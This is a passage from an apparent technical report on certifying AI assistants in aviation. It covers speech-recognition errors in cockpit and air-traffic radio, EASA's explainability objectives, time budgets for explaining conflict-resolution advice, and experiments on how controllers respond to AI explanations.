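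Most of this research concerns the radio, but a cockpit assistant would also hear the pilots talking to each other. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Cockpit* (Ternus, Nareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available models, without adaptation, on 409 segments of such talk from simulator flights. Whisper's large model had the lowest average error rate but occasionally hallucinated, producing text nobody had spoken. Models of the older Wav2Vec type made more errors but did not hallucinate. A garbled sentence may be safer than a fluent but invented one for a pilot who has to catch the mistakes. Hallucinations also complicate HF-22, since a system can't judge the dialogue by how plausible its transcript looks.

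### Callsigns, numbers and meaning

Word error rate treats all words alike. If a system transcribes "turn left heading one five zero" as "turn left heading five zero", it has missed only one word in six, but the heading is wrong by 100 degrees. *A mutual understanding*, an article from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives a similar example in which "heading two six zero" becomes "three six zero" and the aircraft flies north instead of west.

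Callsigns are a particular weakness. In Park and Yang's study, adding synthetic speech lowered the word error rate, but the number of transmissions with a fully correct callsign fell from 79 to 76 out of 133. The best system by word error rate therefore got at least part of the callsign wrong in 43% of transmissions. In a control room, such an error could attach an instruction to the wrong aircraft. A cockpit assistant has an easier task because it mainly has to recognise its own callsign, but it could still miss an instruction or pick up one meant for another aircraft.

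Li and colleagues tested callsigns separately by asking a model whether a recording and a callsign belonged together. The model answered correctly about 89% of the time on their main test set and 76–77% of the time on the Czech-accented recordings. They also describe earlier work that improved recognition by comparing the audio with a list of nearby aircraft from surveillance data. Control rooms already have such a list, so an applicant proposing a system for one has little reason not to use it.

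A high word error rate can also make a system look worse than it is. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) found that general-purpose models supplied with local context accurately identified the transmitting aircraft and its intention despite getting many words wrong. Applicants should therefore report error rates for callsigns, numbers and commands separately. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) takes this approach to checking readbacks, in which a pilot repeats a controller's instruction. Its examples treat a stray "ehm" as harmless and a missing heading as an error.

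Language models that process the transcript add their own mistakes. Chung's model extracted the callsign, command and value from 56 test messages and got everything right in 21. Chung attributes much of the error to inconsistent labels in the test data, such as "at one four knots" where the model gave "one four knots". That is fair, but it also means nobody knows the model's true accuracy. After a language model added summaries of the messages to Li and colleagues' data, only 52% of the captions preserved the numbers. A summary may leave out a number for good reason, but a pilot who needs an altitude should see the original words.

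People still appear to be much better than automated systems at checking readbacks. Chung cites a comparison in which humans judged them with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%, although another study reported a detection rate above 80% for automated methods. Until automated systems are as accurate as people, pilots should hear the radio directly. *AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a cockpit testbed, describes a setup in which the pilot hears the raw audio while the assistant processes a copy, so the pilot still hears the controller if recognition fails.

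### What an error rate means for advice and commands

As an illustration, suppose a pilot and an assistant have 40 spoken exchanges an hour, the assistant understands 97% of them correctly, and the pilot notices 80% of the errors.

- Errors per hour: 40 × 0.03 = 1.2
- Unnoticed errors per hour: 1.2 × 0.20 = 0.24
- Average time between unnoticed errors: 1 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2 hours

Here, 97% refers to whole exchanges. DLR's system recognised more than 97% of words on the apron at Frankfurt Airport, which is much easier to achieve. If each word had an independent 97% chance of being right, a ten-word message would be entirely correct only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the time, giving more than ten faulty messages an hour. Real errors tend to cluster in bad transmissions, and many affect unimportant words, so the true number of faulty messages would probably be lower. Even so, an applicant who quotes a word rate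 as an exchange rate could understate the problem several times over.

For advice, one unnoticed error every four hours may be acceptable. If the captain asks about Lyon and the assistant hears Lille, the answer does harm only if the captain acts on it. The captain could notice the error from the airport name in the display's heading or from the conventional fuel and runway calculation. But the 80% catch rate depends on such cues, and would probably fall if the assistant read out a runway length without naming the airport.

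Commands are different because the system acts on the words it recognises. At the same rate, a fleet that flies 1,000 hours a day would have 240 unnoticed errors daily. EASA's safety guidance for large aeroplanes allows a failure with "major" effects, such as a significant increase in crew workload, no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If every unnoticed error had such effects, the rate would have to fall by a factor of 24,000. Most would be far less serious, but no plausible improvement in speech recognition alone would achieve that reduction.

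Independent checks help more. If a conventional program rejected 90% of the remaining errors, such as an altitude below the terrain or an airport out of range, unnoticed errors would drop to 0.024 an hour, or one every 42 hours. The pilot could also confirm each command on the display before it takes effect. Confirming 40 commands an hour at three seconds each would take two minutes, though many confirmations would come at the busiest times.

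An applicant can sort spoken commands by what happens if the system gets them wrong. Changing the page on a display needs no confirmation, because the pilot sees the result and can reverse it at once. The system should not activate a new route until the pilot approves it on the screen. For the landing gear, the safest design is for the assistant only to remind the pilot, who then moves the lever.

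## Deciding how much the AI should explain, and when

A pilot who has to approve a route on the screen needs some basis for judging it, and so does an air traffic controller who receives a proposed heading. EASA's guidance on operational explainability covers what the system should tell them. According to EASA, control-room supervisors and maintenance engineers also need such explanations.

Explanations for developers serve a different purpose. A map of the pixels that most influenced a neural network's output may help a developer find a fault, but it is of little use to a controller who has a minute to separate two aircraft.

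EASA considers explainability too general to assess as a whole, so Issue 02 breaks the operational kind down into five attributes:

- Understandability means that the user perceives the explanation correctly and can make sense of it during the task.
- Relevance means that the user can judge from it whether a decision or action is appropriate.
- "Level of abstraction" is EASA's term for the amount of detail. In everyday use, a more abstract explanation has less detail in it, so "explanation detail" is a clearer name.
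- Timeliness covers both the moment at which the explanation arrives and the order in which its parts appear.
- Validity concerns whether the explanation is correct.

### Which outputs to explain, and with what

Consider a tool for en-route controllers that predicts when two aircraft will come too close and proposes an instruction to keep them apart. The controller accepts or rejects the proposal and gives the instruction by radio, so the tool is at Level 1B. An applicant can use objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 as a procedure for designing its explanations:

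| Objective | What the applicant does | Possible answer for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decides which outputs need explaining | Proposed instructions do, aircraft labels do not |
| EXP-11 | Makes the explanation clear and unambiguous | Highlight both aircraft and use standard phrases |
| EXP-12 | Chooses content that lets the user judge the output | Show how far apart the aircraft will pass |
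| EXP-13 | Sets the amount of detail | One line by default |
| EXP-14 | Lets users adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation | Controllers can add the second-best option |
| EXP-15 | Sets the timing | Together with the proposal |
| EXP-16 | Provides explanations or further detail on request | One click opens the alternatives |
| EXP-17 | Makes sure the explanation is valid | Test whether the stated reason produced the proposal |

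For EXP-10, the applicant reviews each output relevant to the tasks it listed under CO-02. EASA gives no criteria for deciding which outputs need an explanation. It helps to ask whether the user can check the output at a glance, and what happens if an error goes unnoticed. An alert about two aircraft that are visibly converging on the radar screen needs little explanation. But a proposal to turn a third aircraft to make room for one of them looks like a mistake until the controller knows the reason.

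The tool may also need to explain why it shows no alert. If an aircraft has just changed its route and the tool shows no conflict, the controller can't tell whether the new route is safe or the tool is still using the old one. A small mark on the aircraft's label could show which route the tool is using. An applicant who decides what to explain only from a list of the tool's outputs could easily miss this case.

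EXP-12 is demanding because it requires that the user be able to tell appropriate advice from inappropriate advice. "Turn left to avoid traffic" fails this test, since the same words could accompany a bad turn. "Turn left, passes six miles behind the Madrid flight" is better, because the controller can check the claim against the radar picture. A relevant explanation should contain at least one fact that would look wrong if the advice were wrong.

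EASA suggests six kinds of content for an explanation. For the conflict tool, they might be:

- the goal, such as keeping the aircraft at least five miles apart with the least delay
- the context, meaning the aircraft, winds and restricted areas that the tool took into account
- the reasoning, either as steps or as the weight of each factor
- the trade-offs, such as a longer route for one flight against an extra radio call for the controller
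- the sources, for example radar positions or the flight plan that the airline filed
- the background, meaning the assumptions and context behind the model's training

No controller could absorb all six during a live conflict. The background hardly changes from one conflict to the next, so users can learn it in training. Sources matter most when they disagree, as in EASA's example of two pilots whose weather information comes from different sources and differs in values and reliability. The pilots need to agree on one source before they can agree on a plan.

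The tool should also compute a confidence level for each output, and the explanation should include it where necessary. A figure such as 83% is hard to use because a controller cannot tell from it whether to accept the proposal. EXP-18 requires training and instructions on how to handle the results of confidence monitoring, so the display could show "low confidence" only below a set limit, and controllers would learn to work out their own solution whenever it appears.

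### The cost of too much detail and too little

A detailed explanation may give the user the best understanding of what the system is doing, but it takes attention, memory and time to process, and in a critical situation it can slow the user down. A very short explanation takes less effort to process but may leave the user unable to understand the advice, which also makes the interaction less efficient. EASA concludes that a trade-off between the detail of an explanation and the mental effort it requires "seems to be essential".

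A short explanation can take mental effort to use, because the controller may have to work out what it omits. A controller who sees only "turn left" can accept the proposal blindly or reconstruct the reason from the radar screen, which might take fifteen seconds when reading one more line would have taken three. The total effort of reading and working out what is missing is therefore probably lowest at a moderate length. Beyond that length, each extra line takes more effort to read than it saves, and a controller who is still reading may miss a call from another aircraft.

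In its overview of the AI levels, EASA mentions this trade-off only for Levels 2A and 2B. The guidance on EXP-13 is not limited to those levels, and a user at Level 1B, who has to judge every recommendation, faces the same problem. The objective lists four factors that should determine the amount of detail: the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. The guidance covers only the last three.

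EASA expects experienced users to need less detail than novices, who may need it to follow a proposal at all. But a user can be experienced in the job and new to the tool. A controller with twenty years in the same sector and one week with the tool knows the traffic very well but hardly knows how the tool behaves. That controller needs little explanation of the traffic, and more of why the tool tends to propose turns rather than climbs. Novices need the most detail but are probably also the slowest to absorb it, so more practice in a simulator may help them more than longer explanations during live traffic.

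Explanations should be shorter in urgent situations, when people have no time to take in a long one. The system can add more when little is happening. This is harder to apply at Level 3A, where a person steps in only after an alert. Someone who hasn't been following events needs more background than someone who has, but has less time to take it in. EASA says only that this person will need "the appropriate level of explanation or information".

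Trust is the most troublesome of the three. According to EASA, a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, while one with low trust might ask for more detail before accepting a decision. This plausibly describes how people behave, but it would be a dangerous design rule because users may accept an explanation that doesn't tell them what they need to know.

Suppose a controller has accepted 200 good proposals in a row, and the tool has shortened its explanations in response. The next proposal relies on an outdated flight plan, but the shorter explanation no longer names the source. The controller, already less inclined to check, has lost the cue that might have prompted a check. Because people who check less also find fewer errors, the controller's trust may keep growing, and the explanations would become even shorter.

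EASA's own remarks on trust support a different aim, "calibrated trust", which two pilots' associations call for in a joint position paper (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). It means that people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. A system that reports its faults accurately should therefore sometimes lower trust. EASA notes that an explanation which warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust, but such a warning may be the most valuable one the user ever receives.

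An applicant could let users who know the system well skip reasoning they have seen many times, but still show every user a fixed minimum. For the conflict tool, that minimum might be the one checkable fact, any unusual or outdated source, and a warning of low confidence. EXP-19 already requires part of this. Users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation, with no exception for those who trust the system.

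### Who sets the amount of detail

EXP-14 lets users adjust the level of detail only "where a customisation capability is available", so an applicant need not offer one. Under the guidance, the designer can set a default, users can choose for themselves, or the system can adapt to its surroundings within limits fixed in advance.

A default setting for explanations is the easiest to teach and test because everyone sees the same thing, but it suits hardly anyone perfectly. EASA warns that an explanation can defeat its purpose if its level of detail doesn't match the user's needs or experience.

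Letting users choose how much the AI explains works for people who know what they need, but someone who picks the shortest version on a quiet morning may forget to change it before the afternoon storms. Users also tend to notice the time they spend reading explanations every day and the consequences of missing an error only rarely, so they could drift towards choosing too little detail. Controllers take over from each other during a shift, so the setting has to follow the person and not the screen. Two pilots who look at the same display may want different amounts of detail, and the applicant has to decide whose preference counts.

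Adapting explanations to the situation is the best way to handle urgency, because defaults and personal settings are chosen before anyone knows how urgent a situation will be. As with automatic changes of channel, users can predict these adaptations only if they can predict what triggers them. The time left before a conflict is a good trigger because the tool already calculates it and the controller can see it.

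Designers, users and the tool can all help decide how much the AI explains. Designers could set a minimum and a maximum, users could choose among three settings within those limits, and the tool could drop to the minimum whenever the remaining time fell below a fixed value. Three settings and two degrees of urgency would normally give six combinations to test. If urgent conflicts always produce the same minimum, there are at most four different displays to test.

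### Before, during and after an action

Under EXP-15, the applicant should set the timing of explanations according to how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the output affects the operation. An explanation can come during training, long before an action. Users who have learned how a system works can later construct their own explanation of what it does, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

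Latent explanation takes no time during the operation, which makes it attractive for a busy controller. However, it covers only general patterns. Training can teach a controller that the tool recommends turns more often than climbs, but not that it is using an outdated flight plan this afternoon. An update to the model can also make earlier training wrong.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an AI agent with a history view that users can move through in time. For each conflict, the view shows how the agent classified it, which strategy the agent selected from a ranked library, and how its plan changed as a result. After a training scenario, instructors and controllers can trace how one conflict led to others and check whether the agent's choices match expert judgement. The paper reserves this view for training and validation because the same detail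 in routine operations "would impose unnecessary cognitive burden".

During an operation, EASA's guidance distinguishes three moments.

| Moment | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The outcome affects how the flight or the traffic continues | It takes time when time may be short |
| During the action | The user needs to follow a strategy with long-term effects | It competes with the task for attention |
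| After the action | There was no time earlier, or the user asks for the reason | It comes too late to prevent a mistake |

EASA's example of explaining before an action is an AI that can lower the landing gear. The crew should know beforehand, and be able to acknowledge the action or not, because it affects the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also avoids startling them. Explanations during an action suit longer-term plans, such as a new order of arrivals for the next half hour. After an action, the system may explain itself because the user asked or had put it on hold, because the applicant programmed it to for a good reason, or to update the user's picture of the situation.

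The guidance is inconsistent about urgent actions. It states that the more an item of information concerns short-term tactics, the more it belongs before the action. It also states that a user in a time-critical situation neither needs nor benefits from a real-time explanation, but the guidance on EXP-13 calls for explanations in such situations to be concise, which assumes that the user gets one. Most time-critical actions are tactical, so the applicant has to reconcile these statements.

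One way to limit explanations during flight is for the system to announce an action beforehand and give the reason later, if the pilot wants it. Before lowering the landing gear, the system announces "gear down", and the pilot can object. If the pilot later wonders why it chose that moment, the system can explain after landing. This works for actions that the pilot can judge without knowing the reason. If the pilot needs the reason to spot a mistake, explaining afterwards is too late, and the system needs to act sooner or leave the action to the pilot.

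An advantage of explaining after an operation is that nobody is under pressure. In Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, airline and flight-school training managers recommend a logbook that records what an AI did and when, so that users can review its decisions. Their recommendation concerns AI in training, but a controller could use the same kind of record after a shift. Much of the data should already exist, because EXP-09 requires the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve what is needed to explain the system's behaviour after an operation.

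EXP-16 adds explanation on request, which lets an applicant arrange the detail in layers. The conflict tool could always show the proposal with one checkable fact. A click would open the alternatives, the sources and the tool's confidence, and the full history would be available to review after the shift. A controller with two minutes can then read more, while a colleague with twenty seconds sees only the proposal and the one fact.

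Layered explanations work only if users know when to ask for more detail. A controller who has no doubts about a proposal won't open the second layer, and so won't see sources there that could reveal an unsuspected error. Anything that could reveal a serious mistake therefore belongs in the first layer, and the tool should move an item up when it becomes important. For example, the age of a flight plan can stay in the second layer while the plan is current and appear beside the proposal once the plan is out of date.

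### Checking that the explanation is valid

EXP-17 is one sentence long, and Issue 02 offers no anticipated means of compliance for it. An explanation can be valid in two ways. Its facts can be correct, for example if a crossing aircraft will pass six miles away, as stated. The reason it gives can also be the one that produced the model's output.

The second is much harder to establish. EASA allows applicants to reuse the methods they apply to developers' explanations, such as local approximation, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The simple model is readable, so it can provide a reason in plain terms, but the complex model may have reached the same answer in another way.

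Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the condition it cites. If the tool proposes a left turn because of restricted airspace on the right, they can remove that airspace from the input and run the case again. If the tool then proposes a right turn, the explanation passes. If it still proposes a left turn, either the reason was false or the tool had a second reason it didn't mention. Repeating this over a large sample would show how often the explanations pass.

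*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) takes a different approach for AI agents that control simulated traffic in a digital twin, a computer replica of UK en-route airspace. The agents have to show their plans because planning is a key skill in controllers' basic training. The digital twin can display these plans as strips, a format controllers already use. The paper links this to EASA's guidance on EXP-12, which calls for information about goals, and expects evidence for EXP-17 to come from human assessments of the agents' planning.

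Controllers can tell whether a plan is sound, but they can't see whether a stated reason led to it, so they might accept a false reason that sounds plausible. This matters more for a tool that writes a justification after choosing an instruction than for an agent whose explanation is the plan itself, since the agent's later actions will show whether it follows the plan. An applicant whose tool justifies its instructions afterwards needs to test both how controllers judge the explanations and whether the stated reasons led to the instructions.

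### A trade-off without a measure

Issue 02 tells applicants to balance detail against cognitive cost but doesn't explain how to measure either one or how much cost is too much. Its chapter on human factors lists workload management among seven themes covered "through dedicated objectives". Only workload management and interface customisation lack their own sections, although EXP-14 deals with part of customisation. The objectives on explanation, teaming and communication include workload only as a consideration. For example, the guidance on EXP-13 allows richer explanations for a user whose workload is low.

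EASA's newer documents keep the general idea. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 describes operational explainability as giving the right information, in the right amount of detail, at the right moment. The blog post adds that full transparency of a neural network would be useless to a pilot in flight. According to Halldale, explanations under NPA 2025-07 have to take into account relevance, validity, an appropriate amount of detail and timing.

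Neither account mentions a workload measure or threshold, nor do EASA's summary of the NPA and its announcement of Proposed Issue 03. In September 2026 EASA wrote only that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". Since the rulemaking builds on Issue 02, the rules could well lack a measure too. But the detailed provisions could still contain one, so an applicant should search both drafts before proposing its own method.

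One argument against setting a numerical limit on explanations is that ten seconds may be fine in cruise and far too long on final approach, so any single limit would be wrong for most tools. The minimum crew criteria in Appendix D to CS-25 also list factors to assess without setting a score. But without any measure, two assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same display, and an applicant can describe almost any amount of detail as balanced.

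Without a measure, it is also harder to answer people who want more explanation. In Halldale's earlier article on the NPA, the European Cockpit Association says that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That is a reasonable demand on behalf of engineers and investigators, but pilots would be worse off if a manufacturer met it by putting all this information on their display.

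A sensible compromise is for each applicant to set and defend its own threshold for each output. For the conflict tool, the applicant might require that 19 out of 20 controllers can read the explanation and correctly accept or reject the proposal within 20 seconds, without missing a radio call. Trials would then show whether the design meets that threshold. Technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers methods for evaluating explainability and is also meant for regulators who assess whether explanations are sufficient. It covers AI systems in general, so applicants would still have to derive the thresholds from the aviation task.

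### A time budget for the conflict tool

Time is the easiest part of cognitive cost to calculate, and an applicant can do it before building anything:

time for explanation = time available − time to decide − time to act

The time available runs from when the tool shows the conflict to the last moment the aircraft can start to turn. Suppose the controller needs 15 seconds to decide and another 20 to give the instruction by radio, hear the pilot repeat it and wait for the aircraft to respond. That leaves 25 seconds for the explanation if 60 seconds are available, but only 5 if 40 are available.

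Suppose also that the tool speaks at 2.5 words a second. An eight-word message could be "Turn northbound flight left: conflict with climbing traffic." A 40-word version has room for a checkable fact and an alternative:

> Turn the northbound flight ten degrees left. Otherwise the climbing aircraft will pass within three miles of it. A descent would also work, but it would bring the flight close to other traffic in the sector just below.

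With 120 words, the tool could add its sources, its confidence and the other options it rejected.

| Length | Speaking time | With 60 seconds available | With 40 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 3.2 seconds | Fits | Fits, with 1.8 seconds to spare |
| 40 words | 16 seconds | Fits, with 9 seconds to spare | 11 seconds too long |
| 120 words | 48 seconds | 23 seconds too long | 43 seconds too long |

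The same figures can be used to decide when the tool should shorten its explanations. The 120-word version needs 83 seconds and the 40-word version needs 51 (15 + 20 + 16), so the tool should switch to the short message when less than 51 seconds remain. With less than 35 seconds left, there is no time for any explanation, and the tool has to give the reason afterwards.

This simplified model treats explaining and deciding as separate, although a controller starts to decide while still listening. It also doesn't account for the time a good explanation can save. If the 40-word version cut the time to decide from 15 seconds to 8, it would add a net 9 seconds instead of 16. A message that is too short could lengthen the decision, because the controller would need longer to work out the reason.

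The result also depends on the channel. At a reading speed of four words a second, 40 words would take 10 seconds and 120 words would take 30, which is still too long for the 60-second case. Reading also lets the controller skip to the part that matters, but it takes their eyes off the traffic.

Neither calculation includes the time to notice the message, to understand it after the last word, or to deal with a pilot who calls partway through. Both also use single values, whereas a real applicant would have a range. A design that works for the average controller fails about half of them, so the time allowance should be based on slower controllers on a busy day. The tool's estimate of when the conflict will occur may also be off by several seconds, which would use up the whole margin in the 40-second case.

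Even if each explanation fits the budget for one conflict, the total over an hour could be too much. If the tool makes 12 proposals an hour and each comes with a 40-word spoken explanation lasting 16 seconds, the explanations take up 12 × 16 = 192 seconds, or more than three minutes during which the controller also has to listen to the radio.

The calculation shows which explanations fit the available time, but not whether they are good enough. The eight-word message fits in both cases but contains no fact that would reveal a bad proposal. If nothing longer fits, the applicant could replace some of the message's words with a predicted distance, or set the tool to flag conflicts earlier, which would probably cause more false alarms. If neither change helps, the safety case can't rely on the controller to catch bad proposals at such short notice.

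## What experiments show about explanations, workload and reliance

An applicant who sets a limit on explanation detail is predicting how pilots or controllers will respond to it. Researchers have tested such predictions mostly with air traffic controllers, in European projects that changed what an AI tool displays and recorded what happened. Their results can look contradictory, partly because "it worked" has meant four different things:

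- Workload was acceptable.
- Users understood what the tool proposed and why.
- Users accepted the advice, or said they would like to have the tool.
- Users accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, which can be called correct acceptance.

Only the last of these directly concerns safety. Suppose a conflict tool makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are good and 5 would bring two aircraft too close together:

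| Controller | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 95% |
| Checks each proposal | 90 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 90% | 95% |

The second controller is much safer but accepts advice less often, and both make the same share of correct decisions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* calls accepting incorrect advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. An experiment has to count misuse and disuse separately to tell these controllers apart.

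### Advice in the controller's own style

The MAHALO project tested two ways to make advice easier for controllers to accept: explaining it and matching it to their habits. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the project's simulations in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The simulations took place in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, who had 4 to 36 years of experience. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a new heading for one aircraft when two were on course to meet.

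The advice came from one of three sources: a model of the individual controller's own solutions, a model of the whole group's solutions, or an algorithm that looked for the best solution without taking the controllers' habits into account. The display had three versions. The simplest showed a line for the new heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also included text giving the separation the solution aimed for. Every controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. Two people were excluded because of errors in their data, which left 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

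The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included workload, response time, agreement and understanding. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably when they saw more explanation.

The source of the advice mattered far more. The paper doesn't report standard effect sizes, but its F statistics allow a calculation of partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other measured factors are set aside:

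partial η² = (F × df₁) ÷ (F × df₁ + df₂)

Here df₁ and df₂ are the two degrees of freedom reported with each F. For agreement with the advice, the result is 0.34 in one Italian scenario and 0.53 and 0.61 in the two Swedish ones. These are all large effects. In Sweden, personal advice was among the best rated in both scenarios, but in the Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimised advice and rated it as closer to their own solutions than the advice modelled on those solutions.

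The personal models are the likely reason. The team had too little data to train them properly, so it built them from patterns in six solutions per situation, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time. An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided this problem by showing controllers disguised replays of their own past solutions. According to Westin and colleagues, its 16 controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster. So there is fair evidence that people like advice that resembles what they would have done, but it is much less certain that a model can learn to produce such advice from a realistic amount of data.

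A further analysis helps to explain why more explanation did not raise acceptance. The researchers grouped the controllers by whether they usually kept aircraft about as far apart as the optimised advice aimed to. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, those who did typically left the proposed separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation stated the target separation, so the others could see that they disagreed with it.

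This pattern calls for some caution because seven measures, four sets of scenario data and three displays make up to 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven did, and ten of those pointed the same way, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Judged by acceptance alone, the explanation would seem to have made the tool worse for half of the controllers. Westin and colleagues argue instead that an explanation should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, which may well lead them to change it.

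### Heat maps and storyboards

ARTIMATION compared three displays for the same kind of task. An algorithm tried many sets of flight paths and selected the best one. The plain display, called the "black box", showed only this solution with its instructions. A heat map added green and red areas showing which other paths would have been safe or dangerous. A storyboard presented the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

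*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports on 21 participants in Toulouse: 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work at a control centre. Participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic and then studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions, with scores from 1 to 5. Sensors recorded their brain activity.

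More explanation did not lead to better understanding. The table gives the average scores for two statements:

| Statement | Conflict | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
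| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The heat map and the storyboard were meant to affect responses to the second statement, but they made no difference. All twelve averages are multiples of one ninth, so they can't come from all 21 participants. When the researchers combined the two statements, the plain display scored significantly higher than the storyboard. Trust did not differ between the displays.

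In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. They worried that the heat map would hide other information on the radar screen. Of the students, six preferred the plain display for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a decision is very urgent, and using them for training and for reviewing events afterwards.

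A later paper on the same 21 people, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to explanation. It compared only the plain display and the heat map, and estimated workload from the ratio of two brain rhythms, one of which tends to rise with mental effort while the other falls. Estimated workload was significantly lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and the effect was practically the same size for experts and students.

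The sums of squares in the paper's table give a partial eta squared of about 0.22 (0.313 ÷ (0.313 + 1.139)), so the effect within each person was not negligible, although 21 participants are too few to estimate it precisely. The paper reports the partial eta squared as 0.016, but that figure is the effect's share of all variation, most of which comes from differences between participants' brains.

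The two papers also report opposite results on whether people wanted the heat map. Both combined answers to the same two questions, one about future use and one about liking the interface. Hurter and colleagues found a significant preference for the plain display, with averages of 3.22 against 2.23 for future use and 3.78 against 2.67 for the interface. Cartocci and colleagues found significantly greater willingness to use the heat map. These are the same answers from the same people, so both results can't be right unless the analyses used different parts of the data. The interviews support the 2024 paper's result. Until the researchers explain the difference, an applicant shouldn't cite either result as evidence of acceptance.

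Even the workload result is hard to interpret. Participants may have needed less effort because the heat map made the problem clearer, or they may have thought less about the problem. Scoring the solutions they drew could help show which, but neither paper compares the quality of solutions between displays.

### What operational staff asked for

Participants in the TAPAS project had more realistic work. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes two three-day simulations with staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider. In the first, planners used an AI tool to balance traffic against capacity for the following day. In the second, controllers used one to resolve conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. The researchers observed participants, gave them questionnaires and held group discussions. The paper contains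 no participant numbers or workload scores, so it can't be used to estimate effect sizes.

The planning tool's explanation component let users follow how the algorithm reached its solution at each step, down to a decision tree for a single flight. Users found this excessive for daily work but thought it would probably be useful in certification and training. They wanted instead to see the effect of a measure on each sector, such as the delay it saved and the number of flights it affected. They also said they already trust a black box, Eurocontrol's algorithm for allocating delays, because it has worked for years.

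The team kept the conflict tool much simpler, because resolving conflicts is urgent and safety-critical. It listed each conflict with its severity and ranked the possible instructions, without explaining how the model had arrived at them. Controllers considered this sufficient and would have removed some of it. They asked for:

- the aircraft involved
- the time until the conflict
- the predicted separation at the closest point
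- the best solution, with others available on request
- when or where the aircraft should resume its planned route

The controllers often accepted solutions that differed from their own, as long as these solved the conflict. This is practical in busy traffic, but it means a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that they agreed with the solutions.

At the highest level of automation in the trials, where the tool carried out its own solutions, the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed and took over in every run, which Valle and colleagues say they expected from well-trained staff. Without the number of runs, it is hard to know how reassuring the result is. Even ten detections in ten runs would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The team didn't repeat the malfunctions with a different display, so it is unknown whether the information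 on the screen helped.

Later research has taken up selective explanation. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) reports workshops with expert controllers on what to delegate, how far ahead to preview an action and which actions to explain. The paper's interface shows who is responsible for a task and gives short reasons for proposed actions. Designers can learn from the workshops what controllers consider acceptable, but the workshops did not test how controllers perform.

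### Cockpit and tower prototypes

Cockpit research is at an earlier stage. *FOCUS*, from the HAIKU project, presents an assistant that helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock. It varies the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing and draws attention to information the pilot may have missed. Five professional pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator, in two scenarios designed to startle them, and considered it a valuable addition. The evaluation was qualitative, so it can't show whether pilots recovered faster. A startled pilot can hardly read an explanation, so directing the pilot's eyes to the right instrument may be the most the system can usefully do in those seconds.

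*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, proposes two-way communication between HAIKU's diversion assistant and the crew, so that the crew can negotiate a new route. This could allow tests of explanations that answer an objection, which may work better than a standard text. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes the tower assistant as a prototype at an early design stage, for use in simulations with licensed controllers. Because that assistant acts unless the controller vetoes it, a trial would have to record not just vetoes but also the most important errors, which are the actions that the controller should have vetoed but didn't.

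Larger cockpit trials have now started. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots used an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing in a simulator in September and October 2025 as part of the JARVIS project. The researchers wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it, and how the assistant affects workload and situation awareness. They were still evaluating the data when the article appeared. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) had several airline pilots fly with SafeTeam's unstable-approach tool in a research simulator to study how the pilots worked with it.

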